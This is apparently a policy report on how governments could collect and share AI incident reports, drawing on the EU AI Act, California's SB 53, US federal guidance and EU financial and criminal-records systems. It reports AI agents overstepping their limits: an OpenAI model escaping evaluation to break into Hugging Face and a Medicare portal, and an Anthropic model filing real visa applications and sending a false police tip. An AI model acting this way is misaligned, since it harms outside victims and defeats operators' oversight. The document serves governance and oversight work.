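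The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. That is a good reason to think OpenAI had to report this breach, but the argument would not apply if an unreleased model escaped alone. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) likewise concludes that the law covered the Hugging Face breach but may not cover later ones. OpenAI reported the most serious case but filed nothing formal on RubyGems, which Euractiv takes as a sign that the company may read the duty narrowly.

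California's definition is narrow because legislators amended SB 53 to limit some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press reported that companies would have to report hacking only when it caused physical harm, while New York's bill at the time also covered the potential for serious harm. Mission Local adds that SB 53 applies to incidents outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation and injured nobody, so the state's answer in August was unsurprising.

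The emergency office defended the result, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI had opposed it but has since called for SB 53 to be stronger.

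SB 53 does give officials one way to learn what a company leaves out. It protects whistleblowers who tell regulators about catastrophic risks or violations of the law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). But the legislature removed contractors from that protection, and they may be among the people who run a developer's tests.

New York and Illinois will both require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027, but their definitions are nearly the same as California's. Fischer and Presta find that no known escape has clearly met this standard. A company in a similar position could therefore still have no obligation to report, regardless of the deadline.

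CNA explained in September 2026 that no US federal law generally requires developers to report dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal information leaks. Neither rule would necessarily apply if an agent read public health statistics or edited a wiki.

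In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. A few days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. No reporting statute backs the demand, and it is unclear what a company would risk by ignoring it.

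The day after the task force's meeting, the federal standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance with a much wider definition than California's. Under the guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and so compromises the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company notices any effect. The guidance treats cases where an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving as a different kind of event.

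The guidance also defines near misses as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Companies can share both kinds with the three agencies. Under the guidance, they should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter and work out the root cause before they restart the system. The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications would almost certainly count. For now, the guidance contains the best definition the United States has, but it is voluntary, so companies can decline to follow it and the government can't use it to demand a report.

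Several bills in Congress could change that. CNA describes one that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before anyone is hurt. A Senate proposal would let the Commerce secretary seek evidence that developers were taking precautions. The FRONTIER Act would combine incident reporting with independent audits and emergency powers, and would override state law in some areas. H.R. 9333, the House bill that begins with voluntary steps, is the least strict. If Congress replaced the state duties with a federal one, the country would have something close to a pooled register for its own developers.

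Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 sets up a route for passing reports to a foreign regulator. The AI Act allows for copies to national authorities within the EU, and SB 53 lets California send reports to its governor, its legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. So when OpenAI's notice arrived in Brussels, there was no standing procedure for sending it on to California, and there would have been none for a report going the other way.

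### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026. The brief observes that the public had learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents broke into. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, which suggested to GovAI that those laws had important gaps. It made seven recommendations:

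1. Make companies report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and frank reports by trying out safe harbours, which protect a company that reports from some legal consequences.
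7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would have made the most difference in July. It would end the argument over the EU's testing exemption and fill the corresponding gap in California. California would also have to loosen its harm requirement, which the first recommendation would do. Better tracing could have saved Hugging Face five days of uncertainty.

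Independent investigation addresses a weakness in the review by METR and Redwood Research, who could examine only what OpenAI allowed them to. The EU does not require an outside investigation. An investigator with legal powers could have asked what OpenAI did about the activity it had noticed in May. OpenAI could answer only if it had kept the logs, which is the reason for the fifth recommendation.

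How much work the first recommendation creates depends on how an incident is defined. Developers run enormous numbers of tests, as OpenAI's review of billions of runs shows, and a broad duty to report could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. The federal guidance partly addresses this by requiring a foreseeable or imminent risk, though applying that standard consistently would take some practice. Wei and Heim list uses for incident reports that range from checking whether safeguards work to setting insurance premiums, and these require many ordinary records as well as a few dramatic ones.

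The safe harbour is the hardest recommendation to reconcile with recent events. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under the state's unfair competition law. The suit is likely to increase the fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes. But a broad promise not to prosecute would weaken the only tool the state has so far used against OpenAI over the breach, since SB 53 did not apply.

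None of the seven recommendations concerns where governments should keep the reports. GovAI mostly wants governments to obtain better ones in the first place.

### What a shared database would have changed

If the EU, California and Australia had already pooled their incident records in June 2026, OpenAI's notice to Brussels would have appeared in the database, and California's emergency office could have read a report that state law did not require. This is the clearest gain from pooling. California would probably have learned more than it did from the public announcement, and perhaps a few days sooner.

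Separate registers could have achieved nearly the same. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July gave every authority a reason to ask the others what they knew. Officials would have had to search by the victim's name or by date, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which model to look for. Brussels would also have had to be willing to answer. The victim could also report directly, which Wei and Heim include in their account of reporting systems. Hugging Face reported to the police, but a police complaint does not automatically reach an AI register.

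Neither design would have helped much with RubyGems. OpenAI filed no formal report, so a pooled register, like the EU's own files, would have had nothing on it until the researchers published. The same goes for anything California's threshold excludes. Joining registers lets an official see what the broadest law collects, which is valuable when one country's definition is broader than another's, but it can't supply a record that no law or company has created.

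The Australian delays came mostly from slow discovery. If Australia had adopted New York's deadline and the 72 hours had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, 14 days earlier than the actual report. Even under the stricter rule, the agency would have learned of the break-in 58 days after it happened, because OpenAI took up to 55 days to find it. A deadline that starts with discovery may also discourage a company from looking hard for incidents, unless the law requires it to monitor its agents.

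Late discovery was the main problem in another case that Hoefer describes. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police found out in early October. Küsters reports that OpenAI's monitoring also missed the activity that led to the Hugging Face breach, which was discovered about two months later because of an unrelated outage. A registry can set rules for what happens after someone notices an incident, but it depends on the developer or the victim to notice it.

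A better reporting channel could have saved most of the nine days that the Australian government lost. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that also receives hoaxes, and officials then passed the news from one body to the next. With a single entry point, the same report could have gone to Services Australia, the cyber centre and the AI Safety Institute at once, though each would still have had to check that it was genuine. A pool with automatic alerts could provide this, but so could a well-run national portal, which Australia could build without a treaty.

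Pooling records is more useful for finding patterns. OpenAI agents used the German wiki from May, reached the Medicare portal in June and broke into Hugging Face in July. If each victim's country had recorded its case promptly, an analyst with all the records might have seen that one developer was repeatedly losing control of its agents. This would be harder with separate registers, because an analyst would first have to suspect OpenAI and then ask each country in turn. A shared index of incidents by developer would solve most of that problem without transferring the full reports.

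The victims did not have those records. Services Australia learned of the June break-in from OpenAI's email. Only OpenAI could assemble anything close to a complete list, and it did so by searching its own logs. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts 80 known incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI did not provide detailed information on dozens of them. OpenAI replies that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that every major AI company has the same problem. If OpenAI is right about its rivals, governments are missing several such lists.

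On this evidence, the threshold and the delay in discovery did more damage than the separation of the registers. Pooling the registers would have given California one extra report and made it easier to connect the cases once someone had reported them, but the companies still held most of the information that officials lacked.

### The channel between the United States and China

The same difficulty affects the United States and China, which are on much less friendly terms. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This arrangement is closer to a federation than to a pool.

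Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

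These statements cover how countries should control AI, but not which incidents an official should report, how quickly, or to whom. Whether the visa applications should be reported depends on how an incident is defined. They count as a control incident under the American guidance because a model left its practice environment, but they did no lasting damage, and the State Department processed none of them. Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing about such a case, though it would surely want to hear if a Chinese model had done the same on an American government website.

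The most valuable message might be that an attack was an accident. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials could easily suspect that the US government had ordered it. A prompt explanation might prevent retaliation, but American officials could give one only if the developer had discovered the break-in and told them. In mid-July, they might have had only a police complaint that named nobody to share about the Hugging Face breach, and no general federal law required OpenAI to tell them more.

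China would need reports from its own developers too, because its existing algorithm filings would not by themselves show that an agent had recently escaped. Each government also has a reason to withhold information, since admitting an escape shows a rival what the model can do. A short message confirming that a domestic company's agent was responsible, and that nobody had ordered the attack, would reveal less than the full report, but a government could send it only if it knew whose agent it was.

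## The European Union's dispute over one portal for incident reports

Banks in the EU already report computer failures and cyberattacks to their regulators, but officials have argued for several years about where those reports should go. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires the reports. It also required the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three supervisors for banking, insurance and securities markets, to study whether firms should send all their reports to one EU hub. Their *Report on the feasibility for further centralisation of reporting* (2025) concluded that a hub was feasible but had become hard to justify because national regulators were already paying for their own systems.

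In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single EU portal for incident reports under several laws. Many national governments objected, and in October 2026 they agreed to push for one portal in each country instead.

### Three routes for one report

Suppose a fault stops a bank in country B from processing payments for a morning and also hits its sister bank in country A. Under DORA, each bank must send an initial notification, then an intermediate report and a final one. The EU supervisors compared three ways to route these reports.

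The baseline is the reporting route set out in DORA. The bank in country B reports to its national regulator, using whatever system that regulator has chosen. The regulator then sends a copy to a system that the three EU supervisors share, and may send others to the European Central Bank and the national cybersecurity authority. The EU supervisors consult the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and decide whether the incident matters to other countries. If it does, the shared system alerts the regulator in country A, which can log in and read the report.

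The sister bank has to file its own report in country A. Some countries also require banks to send a separate report to the cybersecurity authority. If both countries do, one fault produces four initial reports.

In the data-sharing model, the banks still report to their own regulators, but each regulator forwards the report once, to a central hub. The hub alerts every authority entitled to read the report. National cybersecurity authorities could also log in to the hub, so regulators would no longer have to send them separate copies.

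In the fully centralised model, both banks report straight to the EU hub, and the regulators in both countries see the reports at the same time. If the EU also changed the rules on joint reporting, the banking group could send one report for both banks. The regulator in country B would still question the bank and check its repairs, and would need its own software for that work.

None of these models is federated in the sense used here. The baseline, which the supervisors call "largely decentralised", puts reports in a central database as well as in national ones. Regulators in one country wait for the EU supervisors to decide that they need to know about a report from another, rather than querying that country themselves.

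Faster sharing would help with only some of the reports. The supervisors' best guess was that about 20% of incidents would affect more than one country.

Firms and regulators saw the choice differently. The supervisors asked their advisory groups, mostly financial firms and trade associations, which model they preferred. Ten members chose the hub, seven chose data-sharing and two chose the baseline. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because firms do the duplicate filing. In an earlier survey, the regulators worried most that someone would steal or alter sensitive reports. Several also feared that they would hear from firms later and lose direct contact with them. They expected a hub to give them quicker access to reports, but lower costs came last among the listed benefits.

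### Why a cheaper system would take over 20 years to pay back

The supervisors first estimated costs as if the EU were starting from nothing:

| | Baseline | Data-sharing | Centralised hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, EU level | €0.4 million | €0.6 million | €9.5 million |
| Set-up, national regulators | €11.3 million | €8.7 million | None |
| Total set-up | €11.7 million | €9.3 million | €9.5 million |
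| Running cost per year | €2.34 million | €1.86 million | €1.90 million |
| Ready | January 2025 | About three years later | At least five years later |

The study's estimate of the build time for data-sharing is "within 3 years" in its summary but three years or more in its conclusions. Its five-year estimate for the hub includes time to change the law and agree who would run it.

On these figures, the baseline is the most expensive design to build and to run. But DORA required regulators to have it working by 17 January 2025, which was also the deadline for the study. By the time anyone could act on the findings, regulators would have spent the €11.7 million, and the EU cannot get that money back whichever design it chooses next.

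Compared with keeping the baseline alone, adding a hub would cost €9.5 million and save €0.44 million a year (2.34 − 1.90), so recovering the cost would take 21.6 years (9.5 / 0.44). The supervisors therefore expected savings only after more than 20 years, "if ever".

The "if ever" is reasonable, because a small change in the estimates greatly changes the payback time. The supervisors set the running costs at a fixed share of the set-up costs, which works out at 20%, rather than measuring them. If the hub cost 10% more to build, or €10.45 million, it would cost €2.09 million a year to run. The saving would drop to €0.25 million a year and the payback time would rise to about 42 years. If the hub cost as much to build as the baseline, it would never pay for itself.

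But sunk costs favour the existing systems only until their software needs replacing, probably well before 21 years are up. Governments will then choose again between paying for many national systems and paying for one. A government that wants a hub could plan for that moment.

It is easier to move from the baseline to data-sharing, because the EU could extend its existing central system. The supervisors thought this made data-sharing better value than the hub, although they gave no separate cost estimate for the upgrade.

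Software accounts for little of the hub's cost. Four companies offered ready-made incident systems for roughly €125,000 to €180,000 a year, and three of them thought they could install one within six months. The high cost comes from registering several thousand financial firms and many more regulators' staff, and giving each person access to the right reports. The supervisors suggested that this might be much cheaper with a digital credential related to the Legal Entity Identifier, the company code that Buckley and colleagues used as a model for AI registers.

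Gartner, a consultancy that assessed the same three models for the supervisors, preferred the hub. It argued that one sophisticated system would cost less in the long run than dozens or hundreds of simple ones. That is a good reason to start with a hub, but a weaker reason to switch to one later. Gartner also did not interview the main users in depth.

All these numbers are rough. The reporting duty was new, so nobody knew how many incidents firms would report. The supervisors had no detailed design for a hub and no date for a decision, and they warned that the legal changes it required could affect the design. They also could not say how hard it would be to connect the hub to national regulators' systems for following up incidents, which ranged from elaborate software to secure email. They wanted to see how the baseline worked in practice before anyone decided on a hub.

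### Why a hub added little security risk

Since regulators worried most about security, the supervisors' finding on it is somewhat surprising: a hub would be only marginally riskier than the baseline.

An intruder who broke into the baseline's central database could already read and alter reports from many countries. A hub would hold much the same material, so the risks to confidentiality and integrity would be similar.

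Availability was the exception, because if the hub held the only copy of each report, a technical failure or an attack could cut off every regulator at once. Under the baseline, the regulator in country B would still have its own file on the bank. The supervisors judged that overall risk would increase only marginally, provided countries kept copies of their reports.

Each of those copies is another place from which data could be stolen. Gartner pointed out that national databases follow different security standards, and thought a well-designed hub might make the whole arrangement safer. The supervisors did not say how likely a break-in was at either level. They warned that a hub would need extensive protection, at a cost they could not estimate precisely. That cost could lengthen the payback time further.

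The finding applies only where a central copy already exists. If AI registers in 27 countries each kept their full records locally and answered queries, an attacker would have to break into all 27 to get every record. Pooling the records would create the risk of losing them all in a single break-in, which already existed in the financial system.

### The Commission's portal

The Commission's plan covered more laws than the supervisors' hub but gave the central system less to do. ENISA would run a single entry point, which would forward each report to the right authorities. A presentation that the Council of the EU circulated lists five main areas of law: cybersecurity, data protection, finance, critical infrastructure and electronic identification.

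A hospital that loses patient records in a cyberattack may have to tell both a cybersecurity authority and a data protection authority, on different forms and by different deadlines, while its staff are trying to restore the computers. The Commission wanted such a hospital to "report once, share many" through a single portal. A single portal also fits the financial supervisors' view that centralising reporting would be more worthwhile if it covered more than DORA.

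The Commission presented the costs to governments on 13 February in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, February 2026). ENISA would need €6 million to develop the portal, €500,000 for each law added later and eight full-time staff to maintain it. A national platform covering only two or three laws would cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million to set up, or more if it was complex, and would need two to four staff.

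If all 27 countries built their own platforms at those prices, they would spend between €4 million and €40.5 million and employ 54 to 108 people. At €6 million, the portal looks much cheaper than most of that range, but several countries had already built national platforms, so part of the saving was no longer available when the Commission made its proposal. The €6 million may also be too low, because the financial hub would have cost €9.5 million, mainly to register several thousand firms, and data protection law alone covers far more organisations. The Commission hoped to use digital identity wallets to identify users, which might reduce the cost.

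ENISA would have 18 months after the law entered into force to build the portal. It would test the portal for each law. If the Commission then found that the portal was unreliable or insecure, organisations would have up to 24 months before they had to use it.

### The objections of six governments

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden rejected the plan in March 2026. Their joint paper, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), makes three main arguments.

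In each country, a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) helps companies that are under attack. The six governments say that companies, especially small ones, have learned over years to trust these teams with embarrassing information. They fear that moving reporting to an EU portal would damage this relationship and might delay help.

They also thought the portal would complicate reporting for most of its users. Most organisations operate in one country or a few, so they rarely have to report abroad. These organisations would have to learn a new EU system while still meeting any purely national reporting duties. The governments wanted the EU to align definitions, deadlines and forms first, because a shared portal cannot remove differences in the underlying laws.

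On security, they argued that the portal would gather information about weaknesses in public services, companies and civil organisations across 27 countries, so a successful attacker would learn where those weaknesses were. They also argued that if the portal failed, organisations in all 27 countries might be unable to report incidents.

The Commission had already addressed much of this in its February presentation, which responded to earlier comments from governments. After a technical workshop with more than 150 participants, the Commission said that the portal would be only a "conduit", which ENISA could build without storing reports centrally. National platforms could connect to it, and companies could still speak directly to their own authorities.

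Leaving out central storage would reduce how much a thief could steal at once. But the Commission's claim that it would mean "no single point of failure" is too strong. An intruder who controlled the portal could still read or misdirect new reports as they passed through. An outage would still stop reports unless companies had another way to file them. Connected national platforms could provide one if they kept working when the portal was down.

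Connecting those platforms would also preserve most of the trusted relationships, since a company could start from the national website it already used. But governments would continue to pay for the websites, so it would be hard for the Commission to offer large savings while leaving national systems in place.

Luxembourg supported the portal on the condition that it worked with the country's existing tools. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (March 2026), which collects comments from several governments, Luxembourg's financial regulator asked how officials in another country would see a report kept in a Luxembourg database when an incident crosses a border. Any federated registry has to answer this question. If ENISA fetches a copy, it still ends up with a database of Luxembourg's reports. Another Luxembourg regulator asked what would happen if the portal sent a report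 to the wrong authority.

The six governments gave no data to support their argument about trust, such as how often companies call their CSIRT before filing a report. The argument is still plausible, since OpenAI's email to the Australian agency went to a public tip-off address and a familiar contact would probably have reacted faster. But a company could file its formal report through a portal and still telephone someone it knows.

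### One portal per country

The six governments proposed that ENISA run only a website explaining who must report what, where and when. The website would not collect reports, but visitors could browse it anonymously and follow links to the right national form.

By late May, the Cypriot presidency of the Council, which was leading the governments' negotiations, had adopted that idea. Its compromise, described in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679, (EU) 2018/1724, (EU) 2018/1725* (2026), would also require every country to set up a national entry point and would include a provision on making these portals work together. More than a dozen countries supported the compromise, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*.

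Denmark was unhappy, as it already has a single national platform for reports under the laws in question and considers it a great benefit. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, it said a similar EU-wide platform would also be useful, but acknowledged that no other country supported one. Denmark's experience is evidence that a single portal can work well, although within one country the same government can give orders to all the authorities behind it.

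The presidency made the duty more flexible in June. The draft in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) would let each country arrange its portal to suit its own authorities. Countries would only have to "endeavour" to make their portals compatible, and ENISA's recommendations would not bind them. ENISA would write open-source software that any country could use. Each country would decide how much information to share about cross-border incidents and who could see it.

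This is much closer to a federation than the Commission's plan. The optional software is probably its most useful part, because countries that run the same program are likely to have compatible fields even if they never share a database. The duty to "endeavour" is weaker, because a country could build an incompatible portal and say that it had tried. The June draft would also let a country share too little about a cross-border incident to be of any use to the receiving authority.

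Governments had expected to agree their position at the end of June. AAVIT, a Czech industry association, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that a group led by Germany asked for more time to assess the whole package, which also changes privacy and data rules. The Council of the EU announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the position keeps the national entry points and the ENISA information service, and adds measures for more uniform notifications and for incidents that cross borders.

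None of this is law yet. Talks between the Council and the European Parliament will begin once Parliament adopts its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that Parliament had not done so by late October. EU leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026. Parliament could still try to restore the single portal, but it would have to persuade governments that almost unanimously rejected it.

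Some duplicate reporting may end whichever portal the EU chooses. The Council wants common templates and would require organisations to report a personal data breach only if it was likely to put people at high risk. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the deadline for those reports would be 96 hours instead of the current 72. Companies would file fewer reports, but authorities would hear of fewer lower-risk breaches and would hear of high-risk ones later.

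### Whether the portals would take AI reports

The Commission left incidents under the AI Act out of its portal. Luxembourg's regulator noticed the omission in March and asked governments to add these incidents. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE had made the same request in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), arguing that an entry point should be "genuinely single".

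There is no clear sign that the Council agreed. Accounts of its October position from Society for Computers & Law and Lewis Silkin describe portals for cyber and data incidents but do not mention AI incidents. The June list of laws that the package would amend includes the AI Act, but amending the Act would not necessarily send its incident reports through a portal.

Leaving AI reports out would split the record of a single accident. After the substation failure in country B, the electricity company might report the power cut through its national portal and describe an unexplained intrusion. Ostrel, the model's developer, would send any report it owed under the AI Act to the AI Office in Brussels, and might describe an agent that had exceeded its instructions. Unless both reports carried the same incident number, officials could easily treat them as two events.

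The Commission estimates that adding another law to its portal would cost about €500,000. Under the Council's plan, each country would have to adapt its own portal, though shared software would reduce the work. In Luxembourg, the regulator that handles most cybersecurity reports also supervises AI products, so it could link cybersecurity and AI incident reports more easily than countries that split those jobs between separate bodies.

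### What carries over to AI incidents

Most countries have not yet built an AI incident system, so the figures for starting from nothing in the supervisors' cost table apply to them more directly than the 21-year payback does. In that case, a hub would have saved €2.2 million in set-up costs compared with the baseline. The supervisors said it would have been cheaper to skip the national systems and build the hub first. Governments that want to pool AI reports should therefore decide on a hub before each commissions its own software.

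Cost is a much weaker reason to choose a hub over data-sharing. Their estimated costs differed by only €0.2 million for setup and €0.04 million a year for operation, far less than the uncertainty in the estimates. With data-sharing, each developer could still report to an authority it knew, and that authority would keep its own copy of the report.

The absolute costs would probably be lower for AI. The financial hub was expensive because thousands of firms had to join it, whereas only a few companies develop the most capable models. There are also fewer reports. The supervisors planned for several thousand incidents a year, while California's attorney general counted 80 known incidents in his case against OpenAI. The supervisors expected some financial regulators with few reports to manage without a dedicated tool. An AI authority that receives one report a week could probably manage with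 encrypted email and a well-kept list.

This would change if governments required reports of near misses, as GovAI recommends, or extended the reporting duty to every hospital, bank and electricity company that uses AI. Thousands of organisations would then need to be registered, and the financial figures would become a better guide.

The argument about trust also depends on who has to report. A small electricity company may know its national CSIRT well and have never spoken to anyone in Brussels, while the reverse could easily be true of Ostrel. Developers of the most capable models already report to the AI Office under EU rules, so a central system for them would not take reports away from 27 familiar regulators. A national portal makes more sense for the companies that use those developers' models.

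The security finding applies least well to AI registers. A financial regulator that joined a hub would add little to what a thief could already find in the central database. Many AI registers have no such database, and a training-run record may contain secrets worth more to a competitor than a bank's account of a failed payment system. Governments could use a shared index instead, but they would then have to answer Luxembourg's question about how an official abroad would see the information left out of the index.

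## How European police and financial investigators query one another's records

Criminal-records offices in the EU deal every day with the problem Luxembourg raised of how an official in one country can see a record kept in another. Since April 2012 they have exchanged convictions through the European Criminal Records Information System (ECRIS), which links national registers without a central database of convictions. Financial investigators can use their own network, FIU.net, to find out whether colleagues abroad are interested in the same people. AI registers could copy parts of both systems and add a cryptographic technique that lets two registers compare lists without showing them to each other.

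### A home register for every citizen

ECRIS makes one country responsible for each EU citizen's record. If a court in country B convicts a citizen of country A, officials in country B must send country A the details and any later changes. Country A stores them with the convictions from its own courts. A judge in country C who wants the citizen's criminal record then needs to ask only country A, which has 10 or 20 days to reply, depending on the type of request.

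AI registers could apply the same rule to developers. Country B would send its report on the substation to country A, where Ostrel has its headquarters, and anyone with a question about Ostrel would know to ask country A. But country A would then be answering questions about a company it may want to protect. This is less of a problem for ECRIS, because few governments have a reason to hide an ordinary citizen's convictions.

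It took ten years to connect everyone. ECRIS began with 173 links in 2012 and reached all 702, one in each direction between every pair of countries, in 2022. These figures for the traffic come from the European Commission's *The exchange through the European Criminal Records Information System (ECRIS)* (2026):

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| All messages, 2024 | Nearly 4.8 million |
| Requests for information, 2024 | 1.2 million |
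| Replies that listed a conviction, 2024 | 197,600 (16.6%) |
| Requests for information, 2020 to 2024 | Nearly 5.5 million |
| Requests that got no reply, 2020 to 2024 | 317,000 (5.8%) |
| Replies sent after the deadline, 2020 to 2024 | Over 500,000 (9.7%) |

On these numbers, about 85% of requests received a reply on time. Punctuality has improved since 2019, when 18.4% of replies were late. But the share of requests that got no reply has risen from 4.1% in 2019, which the Commission calls "alarming".

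Workload only partly explains the late and missing replies. Romania and Poland received the most requests and sent about a fifth of their replies late. Italy received the third most and answered nearly all of them, while Belgium received far fewer and sent 43% of its replies late. Cyprus left 62% of requests unanswered and Bulgaria 31%. An AI register would probably get so few queries that its staff could answer each one by hand. A country that did not reply could not easily blame its workload, so other governments would have more reason to suspect that it was hiding something.

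Most requests (56% in 2024) no longer relate to a trial. Of these, 380,400 came from people who wanted to see their own record, and 233,400 concerned recruitment for work with children. Few of the people checked had convictions, which helps explain why the share of replies that list a conviction has fallen from about 30%.

### Why people from outside the EU needed an index

The nationality rule fails for someone who is not an EU citizen, because no country in the system is the obvious one to ask. A court has to query every other country or proceed without the person's foreign records. Statewatch's *Disproportionate and discriminatory* quotes the EU regulation's description of the result as "a disproportionate administrative burden", which falls even on countries with no record of the person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepted in *Opinion 3/2016* that the reliance on nationality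 justified a parallel system for non-EU citizens.

The idea of an index is older than ECRIS. The European Commission (2006) recalled an earlier plan for an EU index of offenders, containing only enough personal data to identify them, alongside a network of national registers. ECRIS relied on offenders' nationality instead, and the index was revived ten years later to cover the people that rule left out.

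In January 2016 the European Commission proposed a system without a central list. Each country would use Ma3tch, software that financial investigators already used, to turn the identity data of the non-EU citizens it had convicted into a coded "index-filter" that the other countries could search. Governments also wanted to search by fingerprint, but a study finished that June found no mature technology that could match coded fingerprints on such a scale. According to the Commission's *Analytical Supporting Document* (2017), Ma3tch worked well for names and numbers but would have been slower and less accurate for fingerprints. The Commission pointed out that a single database holding all the prints would avoid this difficulty, so it proposed a central index, ECRIS-TCN (for "third-country nationals"). The proposal became law in 2019.

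AI registers could use the decentralised filters that the Commission had to give up, because companies can be identified from text, without fingerprints, provided the registers agreed on how to write each company's name or code. This history is therefore a weaker argument for a central AI index than it might seem.

AI registers would need some way to find records that have no home register. Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so a group of registers that included neither country would have no home register for most of the companies it needed to track. Companies can also move their headquarters, much as people can change nationality. When officials discussed adding EU citizens to the ECRIS-TCN index, they saw one advantage in the fact that changes of nationality would no longer cause problems. National governments preferred not to change a system that worked, but asked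 for a chance to review the question later.

### From a hit to a full record

Suppose a court in country A is about to sentence a woman from outside the EU, and a court in country B convicted her five years ago. Under the Commission's 2017 design, the index works like this:

1. After the first conviction, officials in country B enter her name, other identity details and fingerprints in their local system, which sends them to the central index. The conviction itself stays in country B.
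2. Officials in country A send the index her details and fingerprints.
3. The index compares the fingerprints with all those it holds and separately searches the text, in case only one of the two produces a match.
4. It combines the results and returns a list of countries, here just country B. For a fingerprint match it can also return the stored identity details, so that officials can check they have the right person.
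5. Country A's software drafts an ordinary ECRIS request to country B for the full record.
6. Country B checks the request and replies.

The last two steps take most of the time. The Commission considered storing the convictions in the index too, which would have made them available at once instead of after up to 10 working days. Most governments refused because they wanted to keep control of their data and decide on each request themselves. They also objected because the law at the time required a country to answer only requests for criminal proceedings, and let it apply its own law to others, such as those for border control. Storing the convictions centrally would have made this distinction hard to maintain, because anyone with access would already have had the record.

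The same reason applies to AI registers. Country B might be willing to send the substation report to a safety regulator in country A but not to the ministry that promotes country A's AI industry. It can make that distinction only if country A gives a purpose with its request. The purpose also has to be more specific than "administrative purpose", one of the general headings some countries use in ECRIS requests.

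Even confirming that a record exists can reveal too much. Governments outside the EU would send their queries to Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Eurojust would search the index and report any match only to the countries that might hold the record, which would decide whether to reply. A group of AI registers could handle questions from a rival power in the same way. If the rival received no reply, it could not tell whether no record existed or the holder had declined to answer.

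The ECRIS-TCN index is not yet in use. The *2025 Year in Review* from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large police and border databases, lists an upgrade that connected the ECRIS software to the index. Its *2026 Outlook* listed ECRIS-TCN among the year's planned launches, but in June 2026 the European Commission expected it to start in 2027, eight years after the law was passed. Only about 7% of ECRIS requests concern people from outside the EU (some 88,600 in 2024). The Commission expects many more of these requests once officials can use the index to find out which country to ask.

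### FIU.net and its filters

Every EU country has a financial intelligence unit (FIU), which receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other businesses. A bank reports to the unit in the country where it is established, even if the money came from elsewhere. An investigator in one country looking into a shell company may therefore not know which other units have reports about it. Asking all of them openly would spread the name of someone who may have done nothing wrong.

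FIU.net, which went into operation in 2007, connects the separate databases of national financial intelligence units. Since April 2014 it has included Ma3tch, software that a unit uses to make a filter, which is a list of its subjects without readable personal details. Other units can automatically check their own subjects against the filter and see only whether there is a hit. After a hit, an investigator sends an ordinary request for information to the unit that made the filter.

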